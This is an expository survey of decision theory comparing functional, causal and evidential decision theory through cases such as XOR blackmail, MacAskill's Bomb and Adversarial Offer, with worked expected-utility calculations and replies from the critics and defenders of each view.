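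Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If you see one display 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, although neither affects the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on it. They think a good predictor's model of you is related to you roughly as the two calculators are related to each other. Her forecast and your act both depend on what your decision function returns, even if she made the forecast yesterday.

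This kind of dependence includes causal dependence but excludes mere correlation. A scribe who copies down a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different. But if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris had been green. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, apply the distinction to a predictor who looks only at eye colour. Suppose you have blue eyes, 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and she predicts that you will too for that reason alone. Her prediction doesn't depend on your decision procedure, so under FDT you take both boxes.

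We can now write the three rules side by side. Let U be the resulting utility, A your act, O what you observe, and F(x) the act that your decision function returns when you observe x. "Do" marks a supposition that sets one thing from outside and changes only what depends on it. Each rule tells you to pick the act a with the highest value of:

EDT: E(U | O = x, A = a)

CDT: E(U | O = x, do(A = a))

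FDT: E(U | do(F(x) = a))

Like CDT, FDT uses "do", but you suppose a change in the output of your decision function, so the predictor's forecast changes along with your act. Under CDT you first discard every possibility that conflicts with what you saw, whereas under FDT you use the observation only to pick out which output to consider, in this case your response to a full box.

Suppose, then, that you follow FDT and see the million. If your response to a full box is to take only that box, there is a 99 percent chance that the predictor fills it. In the remaining cases you find it empty and take the $1,000:

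0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

If your response is to take both boxes, she fills the second box only by mistake:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So you take one box and leave $1,000 in plain view. You don't doubt that the million is there, but when you consider taking both boxes, you imagine a situation in which it probably was never there. By the same reasoning, you pay the driver. In Damascus, you stay where you are if the journey to Aleppo costs anything, because you assume Death's book names whichever city you decide on. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which you choose a whole policy, but it leads to the same choices in these problems.

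They offer several reasons for accepting the $1,000 loss. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to one-boxing, it should also be rational to act predictably as though you had. They also find it alarming that an EDT chooser would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the second box, whereas an FDT chooser never expects to lose by learning something. They put most weight on the averages in the table. Two-boxing dominates if you hold the forecast fixed, but CDT and FDT disagree about whether you should. The dominance argument therefore doesn't independently support CDT, nor does FDT's own version of it independently support FDT.

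Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their theory lacks a general account of what would follow if your decision function returned a different output. Logic fixes a function's output on a given input, so supposing a different one is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. In the cases they discuss, they assume that an accurate forecast would change to match the new output and that termites and tumours would not change.

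### XOR blackmail

In the original Newcomb's problem, FDT and EDT both favour one box. To show that FDT is not just EDT in another form, Levinstein and Soares use a case called XOR blackmail. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how you would react to a letter from her. In the letter, she explains that she has sent it if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

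- There are no termites, and you will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and you will not pay her on receiving the letter.

XOR, short for "exclusive or", combines two statements into one that is true when exactly one of them is true. MIRI announced the case in a March 2017 post, *New paper*, about an early version of the paper. In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling the case blackmail, and the predictor indeed makes no threat. She did not put the termites there and won't remove them if you pay.

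Suppose that the chance of termites was 1 percent before any letter came, and that the predictor is never wrong.

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| You would pay | no letter; lose $1,000,000 | letter; pay $1,000 | $10,990 |
| You would refuse | letter; lose $1,000,000 | no letter; lose nothing | $10,000 |

A person who would refuse is better off by $990 on average, which is the $1,000 payment times the 99 percent chance of having to make it. Termites are equally common in both rows. Soares, in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), describes the choice as whether to spend $1,000 to make sure that the letter comes only when you have no termites. (The formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a slightly larger loss for payers, $11,000, because it charges them the $1,000 even when they have termites and receive no letter.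 The verdict is the same.)

Now suppose that you have the letter in your hand. If you follow EDT, you reason that if you pay, there are no termites and you lose only $1,000, while if you refuse, there are termites and you lose $1,000,000. So you pay. If you follow CDT, you reason that the termites are either there or not, and that paying makes you $1,000 poorer in both cases. Let p be your credence that they are there:

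U(pay) = −$1,000,000 × p − $1,000

U(refuse) = −$1,000,000 × p

FDT also recommends refusing, but FDT and CDT choosers disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose one of each refuses and discovers termites. The CDT chooser thinks that if he had paid, he would still have received the letter and would have lost $1,001,000. The FDT chooser thinks that if he had paid, the predictor would not have written to him, and he would have had termites anyway.

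The predictor can collect from every EDT chooser whose house is sound, because the chooser's payment makes her letter true. She has no reason to send false letters to people who would refuse. Yudkowsky notes that these people hear from her only when they have termites, so the letter is a free and valuable warning.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) had published a harsher version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, in which an artificial agent trades stocks. The agent estimates a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has read its source code sends a message demanding $100 million. An EDT agent pays, because refusing would be evidence that the scandal is real. Before any message arrives, the expected loss is $100.2 million for an agent that would pay and only $600,000 for one that would refuse.

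### The misleading inference and an evidentialist reply

The EDT chooser reasons correctly that, among people who have received the letter, all those who pay have sound houses and all those who refuse have termites. Her critics say this is no reason to pay, because the difference comes entirely from how the predictor selects recipients. Suppose 10,000 people would pay and 10,000 would refuse, and 100 people in each group have termites. The predictor writes to the 9,900 payers without termites and the 100 refusers with them. The 100 payers with termites get no letter, so they are missing from the comparison. Paying is a sign that a recipient belongs to a luckier group, but it has no effect on whether the house has termites.

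An evidentialist can reply that the comparison between the two groups of 10,000 applies to a random homeowner, whereas you have the letter, and everyone who was in your position and refused lost $1,000,000. An anonymous correspondent of Soares's made a similar point in the exchange that MIRI published, saying that never paying seems the best strategy at the start, but paying seems best once you know that you will receive a letter. An EDT chooser can accept both claims. Before the letter arrives, she would spend up to $990 to bind herself to refuse, and afterwards she pays. Causal theorists can hardly object to the change of advice as such, since they would precommit to one box in Newcomb's problem but take both later. They have to object instead that paying does nothing about the termites, which evidentialists already accept.

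Soares told his correspondent that if you pay, even with the letter in hand, you are "basically just burning $1000". He also pointed out that the case doesn't need a perfect predictor. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, a reader who refuses has a 50 percent chance of termites, and one who pays has a chance of about 1 in 10,000, so EDT still favours paying. He thought that 51 percent accuracy might be enough if termites cost sufficiently more than the payment. With the figures above it isn't, because the expected termite damage is only about $790 lower for a reader who pays than for one who refuses, which is less than the $1000 payment.

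The tickle defence does not help here, because an EDT chooser who knows her own desires perfectly still doesn't know whether there are termites, and so she will pay. Jeffrey's ratifiability test does rule out paying. Once she is confident that she will pay, she is confident that there are no termites, and refusing would save her $1,000, so only refusing is ratifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ratification does not help either, since she pays even when she knows that she is going to pay, but that is true of plain EDT, not of EDT with Jeffrey's test. An evidentialist could adopt the test and keep her money, but she would then have to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

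Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, suggests another way to avoid paying. Suppose the predictor forecasts your reaction by simulating you. The simulation would be useless if you could tell you were in it, so when you read the letter you can't be sure that you are the real homeowner. Treutlein holds that this makes a person's reasoning "more updateless", because she reasons as someone who doesn't yet know which situation she is in. If the predictor runs the simulation whether or not there are termites, someone reads the letter in either case, so you might leave your credence in termites at 1 percent. The expected losses are then the averages in the table, and under EDT you should refuse. But if you instead weight each possibility by the number of readers in it, your credence in termites is about 2 percent if you refuse and 0.5 percent if you pay. That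 difference is worth nearly $15,000 to you, so you pay.

Lewis charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, prefers to reserve that description for a theory that would have you manipulate your beliefs directly, say by taking a pill that makes you think everything is fine. EDT does not recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail still supports Lewis's charge, but they offer their own case that needs no extraordinary predictor.

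In Isaacs and Levinstein's case, captors toss a coin and will torture a prisoner named John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light that is red with 90 percent probability if the coin landed tails and 10 percent if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin, and his captors then erase his memory. John is certain that he always decides the same way. If he doesn't pay, a red light leaves him 90 percent confident that they will torture him. If he pays, he may have already rigged the light he sees, so his confidence falls. Under EDT he should therefore pay, even though paying only makes the light less informative. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the argument relies on a disputed view about how people should revise their credences when they don't know which round they are in.

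### Being the kind of person who does well

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) includes parts of the report he wrote on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper as a referee for a philosophy journal. He had recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. His central objection is that people can benefit from being a certain kind of person even if it isn't rational to act as that kind of person does. Decision theorists had long accepted that people are sometimes better off irrational. Schwarz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares treat this fact as a reason to call the irrational acts rational.

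Schwarz asks you to imagine that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and that a blackmailer will keep quiet if you pay her $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not perfect, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. Under FDT you may have to refuse, because a person who refuses would probably not have received the demand. Schwarz replies that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table", since you have already received it.

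FDT's recommendation here depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and she always blackmails people who would pay, paying costs you $1, and refusing costs you $1,000,000 times the chance that she blackmails someone who would refuse. FDT therefore recommends refusing only if that chance is below one in a million. When a commenter objected that FDT recommends paying a small enough demand, Schwarz answered that for some highly reliable but fallible blackmailer, it still recommends refusing to pay $1. The example still works, but it needs a far better predictor than the ones in most versions of Newcomb's problem.

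Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT choosers do better. Among people who face the same situation, CDT choosers do better. If two people see the million, the one who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more. If two people receive the blackmailer's demand, the one who follows CDT loses $1 and the one who follows FDT is ruined. (Schwarz says that CDT choosers also do better when they see an empty box, but in Drescher's version the forecast concerns only your response to a full box, so an FDT chooser who finds the second box empty also takes the $1,000.) FDT choosers do better if you also count how often people get into each situation. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count this, but he thinks the best design depends on the agent's surroundings, which might include someone who punishes followers of FDT.

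Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated the last point. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what you do and not on which theory led you to do it. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because the predictor punishes two-boxers whatever their reasons. Schwarz replies that a causal theorist won't accept this definition because, by CDT's standard, what you receive in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the box, which you can't control.

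Schwarz suggests that an engineer could change what the agent cares about and keep CDT. A proud person who would rather suffer along with the blackmailer than submit can refuse to pay under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. Someone who values keeping promises can reach the city in the same way. Such people would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks that Newcomb's problem practically never arises.

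Another of Schwarz's examples involves no predictor. You are sure that having children would make you miserable, but you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells you to have children, and someone in your place who followed CDT would have a much better life. Some commenters called the story inconsistent because your existence seems to depend on your father's choice, but his own existence did not. Schwarz replied that he had assumed only that you have evidence about your father, and that this evidence might be misleading.

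Schwarz also doubts that the missing account of mathematical falsehoods is a detail to fill in later. In a proof by contradiction, anything follows from a false supposition. If suppositions about your decision function worked like that, you could infer from "FDT recommends two boxes" both that the second box is empty and that it contains a million. He asks why Yudkowsky and Soares don't instead have you suppose that you are the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is an ordinary supposition that could be true.

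Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about the acts themselves from neutral premises. Each side can still look for cases in which the other's advice is harder to accept. FDT implies that you should give up $1,000 that you can see in the transparent-box problem, and that you should choose a box that you know will kill you in Bomb, which MacAskill published the following year.

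## MacAskill's Bomb: a known bomb and a reliable predictor (2019)

People who follow FDT in the transparent-box problem give up $1,000 they can see, and nearly all of them leave with $1 million. In Bomb, they nearly always save $100, but very rarely one of them has to take a box she knows will kill her. MacAskill (2019) introduced the case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong. Carl Shulman had suggested that he write something quick about why academic decision theorists were unmoved by a theory that many people on the forum took very seriously.

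### The case

You face two open boxes, called Left and Right, and you must take one of them. Left contains a live bomb. If you take Left, you will set it off and burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but you have to pay $100 to take it.

A predictor who died long ago forecast your choice by simulating you. She put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

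MacAskill adds that you are the last person in the universe. You have a happy life, you will never meet anyone else, and nobody will ever predict your actions again. So you can't take Left to protect your reputation or to do better with a later predictor.

| | She predicted Left (no bomb) | She predicted Right (bomb in Left) |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | lose nothing | burn to death |
| Take Right | pay $100 | pay $100 |

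Neither act dominates, because the better act in each column is the one the predictor expected. Both forecasts are therefore self-fulfilling.

Some later versions state the rule backwards. In *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), Stuart Armstrong first writes that the predictor put the bomb in Left if she predicted *Left*, but the rest of his discussion follows MacAskill's rule. A reader of *Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* (2020) told its author that parts of the case looked backwards there too. If the rule were reversed, there would be nothing to argue about, because people who take Left would nearly always find a bomb in it. Right would be the better choice both before and after the prediction, and the predictor's note would make no sense.

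### What each theory recommends

Let L be the value of your life to you in dollars. Under CDT, you hold fixed what you cannot affect, and the bomb is already in the box. Your credence that it is there is 1, so:

U(Left) = −L

U(Right) = −$100

EDT gives the same figures, so both theories recommend Right. Because you have seen the bomb, your credence that it is there is still 1 given that you take Left.

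EDT and CDT agree only because you know what the predictor did. If the boxes were closed and there were no note, taking Left would be very strong evidence that it was empty. EDT would then recommend Left, because its expected cost would be 10⁻²⁴ × L, against $100 for Right. CDT's advice would depend on your credence p that the bomb was there, because Left would be worth −pL. If you value your life at $10 million, Left is better when p is below 1 in 100,000. If you follow CDT and expect to take Left, p is far below that threshold, but if you expect to take Right, p is close to 1. Both choices would therefore be ratifiable, as they were with boxes A and B. When you open the boxes and find the bomb, p becomes 1, and only Right is ratifiable.

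An FDT chooser asks what would follow if her decision function returned a different output in response to this bomb and this note. As MacAskill applies the theory, if the function returned Left, it would have returned Left in the predictor's simulation too. She would then have put no bomb in the box, and you would have saved $100. In the notation used earlier, where F(x) is the act your function returns when you observe x:

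E(U | do(F(note and bomb) = Left)) = −10⁻²⁴ × L

E(U | do(F(note and bomb) = Right)) = −$100

On MacAskill's reading, functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking Left, even though you can see that it will kill you. Yudkowsky and Soares published their paper on FDT two years before Bomb appeared. Defenders of FDT have mostly accepted MacAskill's reading. In *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn (2021) agrees that the theory recommends Left and argues that Left is correct.

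### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill thinks no theory with this result can be right, because such a theory violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain of the state of the world and of the utility each act would bring, you should choose the act with the highest utility. He considers this one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory. We use expected utility to cope with uncertainty, and when none remains, we can simply compare the utilities of the acts.

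CDT and EDT both satisfy the principle. If you are certain of a state k, both formulas assign weight 1 to k and 0 to every other state, so the value of an act is its utility in k. FDT doesn't satisfy it, because when you suppose a different output of your decision function, you also suppose a different history, in which the predictor might never have planted the bomb.

MacAskill gives two answers to the objection that nobody should ever be completely certain of a fact about the world. First, if a proposition is part of your evidence, your credence in it is 1, so whether you can be certain depends on what counts as evidence. Second, we could state a very similar principle for people who are only close to certain.

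The second answer needs some care because the predictor in Bomb is more reliable than anyone's eyesight. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that you would see a bomb in an empty box. If you take Left, either the predictor made her one mistake in 10²⁴ or you are seeing a bomb that isn't there, and the second explanation is 10¹⁵ times more likely. An EDT chooser would therefore take Left, because she would conclude that it is almost certainly safe if she takes it. But she should also doubt what she has been told about the predictor. A commenter under MacAskill's post thought it more probable that you had been misinformed about the predictor. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor puts a bomb in everyone's box, that becomes the best explanation of what you see, and EDT recommends Right again. A principle for people who are close to certain would therefore have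 to require that they stay close to certain whichever act they suppose they will perform.

Other replies to MacAskill criticize Guaranteed Payoffs itself. Armstrong, commenting on the original post, pointed out that it forbids you to pay the driver who rescued you from the desert, since no uncertainty remains once you are in the city. Vaniver, who works at MIRI, described a bet on a fair coin in which you win $2 or lose $1. The predictor will pay you only if she predicts that you would have paid her after a loss. After a loss, you know the outcome for certain, so under Guaranteed Payoffs you should refuse to pay. A reliable predictor will therefore refuse to pay you when you win, and you gain nothing from the bet. Someone who would pay after a loss gains 50 cents on average.

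These cases show that Guaranteed Payoffs has a drawback, but causal theorists already accept a similar one in Newcomb's problem. The principle also appeals to people who disagree about Newcomb's problem, since both CDT and EDT satisfy it. Still, anyone who is sure that paying the driver is rational, and not just because she cares about keeping her word, has a reason to reject the principle that is independent of Bomb.

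### The odds in advance

Defenders of Left compare the two choices from the standpoint of someone who doesn't yet know what the predictor did. Consider two policies:

- **Always take Left.** The predictor almost always foresees this and puts no bomb in Left. Once in 10²⁴ times, she makes a mistake and you die. The average cost is 10⁻²⁴ × L.
- **Always take Right.** You pay $100 whatever she predicted.

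Judged in advance, Left has a lower expected cost than Right if 10⁻²⁴ × L is less than $100, or L is less than $10²⁶. The world economy, at roughly $100 trillion a year, would take about a trillion years to produce that much. If you value your life at L = $10 million, the expected cost of Left is about a quadrillionth of a cent. If you gave your life infinite value, FDT would recommend Right, but you would also have to refuse the risk of crossing a street to collect $100.

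The argument depends on the predictor's extraordinary accuracy.

| Predictor's error rate | Left is cheaper in advance if your life is worth less than |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in a billion | $100 billion |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | $10²⁶ |

With the 99 percent predictor from Newcomb's problem, almost everyone should take Right under FDT as well.

The calculation also assumes that the predictor forecast what you would do *on reading the note*. MacAskill says that she simulated you, but not what the simulation saw. A commenter on a later critique of FDT asked why its followers wouldn't adopt the rule "Take left, unless you see evidence that Omega put the bomb there" (Omega is a common name for the predictor). If the simulation saw no bomb and no note, this rule would be the best one. The predictor would almost always forecast Left and leave it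 empty, and after one of her rare mistakes you would see the bomb, take Right, pay $100 and live. FDT would then recommend Right to someone who sees the bomb. But if she forecast your response to the note, the rule would have you take Right, so she would almost always predict Right and put the bomb in Left, and you would pay $100.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) calls the original case underspecified and offers a version named Bomb* that removes the ambiguity. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor forecast what you would do in exactly this situation, with a bomb visible in Left. A harmless glitter bomb in Right, which would take you hours to clean up, replaces the $100 fee. The comparison in advance has the same result as in the original. If you would take Right, you will almost certainly have to clean up glitter, and if you would take Left,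 you have a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death.

Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, argues that the odds in advance matter even to someone who already knows the result, because they are part of the problem as MacAskill stated it. The error rate implies that things could have gone differently, and Demski thinks a decision problem should always come with a definite account of how people come to face it. Given such an account, we can ask how well each policy does on average, using the probabilities that applied before anyone learned what the predictor did. By that standard, a policy of taking Left does better than a policy of taking Right.

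MacAskill replied with an example about sandwiches. You used to think you preferred avocado to hummus, but you have now tasted both and found you prefer hummus. Avocado looks better by your earlier probabilities, but you should obviously choose hummus. Demski explained that this reply fails because he is evaluating policies. Before tasting anything, you would have given a higher expected value to "choose whichever I turn out to prefer" than to "choose avocado whatever happens". The best policy in ordinary cases is to respond to what you learn, but this isn't true in Bomb because the predictor decides what to show you by forecasting how you would respond.

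### Whether rarity helps

Heighn defends Left mainly by arguing that people who would take it almost never face the situation. In all but one of 10²⁴ cases, the predictor foresees their choice and they keep both their lives and their money. Heighn quotes Vaniver, who thought MacAskill had focused on the one failure and ignored all the successes. Vaniver compared this to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed, when we should judge them by what they knew at the time.

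If 10²⁴ people who would take Left and as many who would take Right met the predictor, on average one person in the first group would read the note and burn to death. Nearly everyone in the second group would read the note, and together they would pay about $10²⁶. The people who take Left therefore do far better when we count everyone who meets the predictor, but among those who read the note, the people who take Right do far better because they all survive. Schwarz had drawn the same contrast between CDT and FDT choosers when he discussed his blackmail case.

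The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, replies that the rarity of the case doesn't matter. The person is certain what will happen if she takes Left, and she gets nothing in return for her death. Some followers of FDT had objected that her disposition to take Left made her better off. He answers that the disposition doesn't benefit her when she has to choose.

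Vaniver's comparison is weak here, because the passengers didn't know that their plane would crash. A closer parallel would be an airline that gives $100 off to anyone it reliably predicts would board a plane even knowing that it would crash. If crashes are rare enough, you might be glad to qualify for the discount. But if you learn at the gate that your plane will crash, the discount seems a poor reason to board.

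Demski instead compares a person who objects to Left after seeing the bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. The gambler's complaint is a bad one, but he has already lost and has no decision left to make, whereas the person reading the note can still save her life for $100. The two cases would be alike only if she had bound herself to Left beforehand.

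*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* bases its defence on such a commitment. The post asks you to resolve, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. It then imagines someone who made this resolution long ago and now faces Bomb*. He weeps, curses the predictor for her mistake and reaches for Right, but takes Left because he cannot bring himself to betray his past self. The post presents this as a way to keep FDT's recommendations without calling them rational. In its view, decision theory covers rational choices, and a separate "commitment theory" covers how we should force our future selves to be irrational. This makes Left easier to understand but concedes most of what MacAskill wanted, since he was writing about which choice is rational.

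Other critics think that the horror of the example distorts people's judgement. Armstrong dislikes thought experiments in which one outcome matters far more than the other, unless the size of the stakes is the point, because fear pushes people towards the safe option. A commenter on MacAskill's post described a button that gives you $100 but has a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning you to death. The commenter expected most people not to touch it, although everyone takes larger risks for less, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Under FDT, you would still pay that fine when you could avoid it for $100. The lower stakes may weaken the reaction against FDT, but MacAskill's argument still stands because the choice violates Guaranteed Payoffs in the same way.

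### Cutting off a leg

Bentham's Bulldog also gives a case in which the bad situation is not rare. Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you to forecast whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. She is right 99.9 percent of the time. She wakes you if she expects you to cut off the leg and otherwise lets you sleep. Waking up is very good for you.

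Thirty years after waking, you are wondering what to do about your leg. Let W be the value of having woken up and C the cost of losing the leg. A person who would cut it off has a 99.9 percent chance of waking, and a person who would not has a 0.1 percent chance:

Would cut: 0.999 × (W − C)

Would not cut: 0.001 × W

Under FDT, you should cut off your leg unless losing it (C) would be at least 998/999 as bad as never having woken up (W). Under CDT and EDT, you should keep it, because you have been awake for thirty years and nothing you do now can change that. Bentham's Bulldog finds it crazy to cut off a leg to make waking more likely when you are already certain that you are awake.

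Heighn's defence of Left doesn't carry over to this case. If equal numbers of people would and would not cut off a leg, 999 out of every 1,000 who wake are people who would. These people face the choice routinely, and according to FDT, they should all cut off a leg.

But the leg case is also much closer to Parfit's hitchhiker than Bomb is. The person who cuts off her leg has had thirty years of waking life, which she would almost certainly have missed if she were someone who would refuse. In Bomb, the person who takes Left on reading the note has received nothing, because the predictor was wrong about her. A defender of FDT can therefore say that she gives up her leg in exchange for those waking years, just as the hitchhiker gives up $1,000 in exchange for rescue. Anyone who rejects that description needs to explain why the hitchhiker should pay, or accept that she shouldn't. A causal theorist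 who would pay the driver only to keep his word can answer that the sleeper made no promise and that the predictor gains nothing from her leg.

### Predictors, algorithms and calculators

Bomb is the first of MacAskill's objections to FDT, and several others concern the link between your decision and the predictor's forecast. A predictor doesn't need to run anything like your algorithm. She might look only at your nationality, if Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both. She might know how you chose on earlier occasions, or have painted a box in your favourite colour, knowing that you will struggle not to pick it up. On the most natural reading of FDT, these are mere correlations, like eye colour in Levinstein and Soares's example, so you should take both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT recommends two-boxing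 in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though one-boxing in that problem was supposed to motivate the theory.

Heighn accepts the verdict but denies that it is a problem, arguing that two-boxing is the right answer in such a case, whatever originally led people to develop the theory. Demski is more sympathetic. He agrees that FDT seems to recommend two-boxing more often than it should, but suggests that even the Scottish case might involve some dependence. If 10 percent of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children and it shaped how they choose, then supposing that you chose differently might mean supposing that they did too. The objection should trouble anyone who favours one box simply because the choice is good evidence about the contents, but EDT already fits that reasoning.

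MacAskill also argues that FDT makes rational choice depend on trivial physical differences. Suppose a physical process, such as a brain lesion, makes people take one box and also causes the money to be in it. Under FDT you should take both boxes. Now suppose an agent looks for the lesion and fills the box accordingly, and the process gradually becomes more like a real predictor. At some point FDT's advice must jump from two boxes to one, but it is hard to believe that a tiny change could make that difference.

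Heighn replies that what matters is whether the agent's forecast depends on the same function as your decision, not how sophisticated she is, and that you should still take both boxes if she looks only at the lesion. Vaniver adds that decisions often change abruptly. If one hotel slowly raises its price, at some point you will switch to the other. But the two hotels are almost equally good when you switch, while MacAskill worries that one-boxing might suddenly become better by hundreds of thousands of dollars. A defender of FDT can remove the jump by letting dependence come in degrees, or by having you assign a probability to it, as Armstrong did in his comment on the post. The value of one-boxing would then rise gradually to equal that of two-boxing before overtaking it.

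MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about whether two things run the same algorithm. He imagines a calculator from a foreign land that works like ours, except that it displays a minus sign when ours doesn't, and vice versa. If the foreigners use the sign as we do, their calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign. If they use a minus sign to mark *positive* numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notations. The physical workings of the machines don't determine which description is right. So even when a predictor simulates you, whether she ran your algorithm, and therefore what FDT recommends, depends on how someone interprets her computer's output.

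Armstrong thinks the calculators are easy to deal with because you can translate each one's answers into the other's by adding or removing a minus sign. They are therefore the same up to relabelling, which is all FDT needs. A commenter made a similar point in 2026, when Bentham's Bulldog reused the example: if you know what one calculator displays, you can work out what the other displays. These answers resolve the example, but the general worry remains. With enough freedom to relabel, almost any complicated process matches almost any algorithm. MacAskill supposes that some part of the US economy happens to match your algorithm. To suppose that your algorithm gave a different answer, you would then have to suppose a different economy as well. A workable FDT must therefore restrict which relabellings count, and Armstrong tries to do this with a "pragmatic" version of the theory.

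### Who ends up better off

Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on the utility that people achieve, but MacAskill complains that they apply this test inconsistently. Sometimes they seem to ask which procedure would serve a person best over her lifetime, and sometimes which act is best in the situation at hand. In chess, you win by checkmating your opponent's king, but you play better if you follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing out your queen too early. Similarly, the best procedure for making decisions may differ from the standard that makes a decision right. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be such standards, so he finds it odd to treat FDT as their rival.

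MacAskill suggests using CDT to evaluate everything, including acts, rules, characters and dispositions, and calls this Global CDT. Before the predictor in Bomb runs her simulation, the best disposition to acquire is one that would lead you to take Left, because acquiring it would cause her to leave that box empty. Once you read the note, the best act is to take Right. If the disposition is firm enough, you will wrongly take Left and die. MacAskill sees no contradiction in saying that a good disposition produced a bad act.

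Bentham's Bulldog agrees, and adds that someone can always invent a predictor who favours the other side. For example, a predictor could make two-boxers rich by giving a million dollars to anyone she expects would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) answers that an FDT chooser who knows that this predictor exists will also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and will collect the million along with the $1,000. The chooser loses only if the predictor simulates her while hiding the real situation from her. For every trick of that kind, we can build a reversed version in which CDT choosers lose instead, so the tricks favour neither theory.

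That may be a good reason to set aside the reversed Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't apply to Bomb. The predictor in Bomb responds only to which box you would take, so the problem is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's own definition.

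## How a predictor can take money from a causal decision theorist (2017–2021)

In Bomb, an FDT chooser burns to death when she could have paid $100 and lived. Critics of CDT wanted a comparable case against CDT, in which a causal chooser loses money he could have kept by walking away. Newcomb's problem doesn't provide one, because a two-boxer leaves with $1,000 that he didn't have before. Since he expects the second box to be empty, he would never pay more than $1,000 to play. He can also reply, as Lewis did, that the million was never there for him to take.

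Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, explain why a voluntary loss would be more damaging to causal decision theory than a missed reward. A predictor who rewards followers of a rival theory doesn't make anyone hand over money they are free to keep. You might also ignore Newcomb's problem because you will never face it, but someone who can profit from causal decision theorists has a reason to look for them.

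### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* came close to such a case with the Frustrater, which circulated from 2017. You may take box A, box B or an envelope that holds $40. A reliable predictor has already divided $100 between the boxes. If she expected you to take A, she put it all in B, and if she expected you to take B, she put it all in A. If she expected you to take the envelope, she put $50 in each box.

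Under CDT, you never take the envelope. Whatever the predictor did, the boxes hold $100 in total, so U(A) + U(B) = 100. At least one box must therefore have a utility of 50 or more, which is higher than the envelope's 40. But the box you take will probably be empty.

A causal decision theorist can't give Lewis's reply here, because every chooser's room contains $140, whatever the predictor expected. Still, he only misses a gain and doesn't lose any of his own money.

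### Two boxes for sale

Oesterheld and Conitzer turned the missed gain into a loss with a case called Adversarial Offer. Like the man in Damascus, the buyer in this case wants to do whatever the predictor did not expect. (Stuart Armstrong had posted an almost identical scenario online.)

A seller offers you two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. You may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy. You both believe her prediction is accurate with probability 0.75, and you have no way to make a random choice that she couldn't foresee.

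| | She expected you to buy B1 | She expected you to buy B2 | She expected you to buy neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | lose $1 | gain $2 | gain $2 |
| Buy B2 | gain $2 | lose $1 | gain $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If you buy a box, it contains money only if she was wrong about you, so your expected result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

The seller expects to gain the same $0.25. EDT therefore tells you to buy neither box, and so does FDT.

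Under CDT, you use your credence that a box contains money *before* you take your own choice into account. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be your credences that she expected you to buy B1, B2 or neither. These add up to 1. B1 contains money unless she expected you to buy it, and the same goes for B2:

P(money in B1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in B2) = p₀ + p₁

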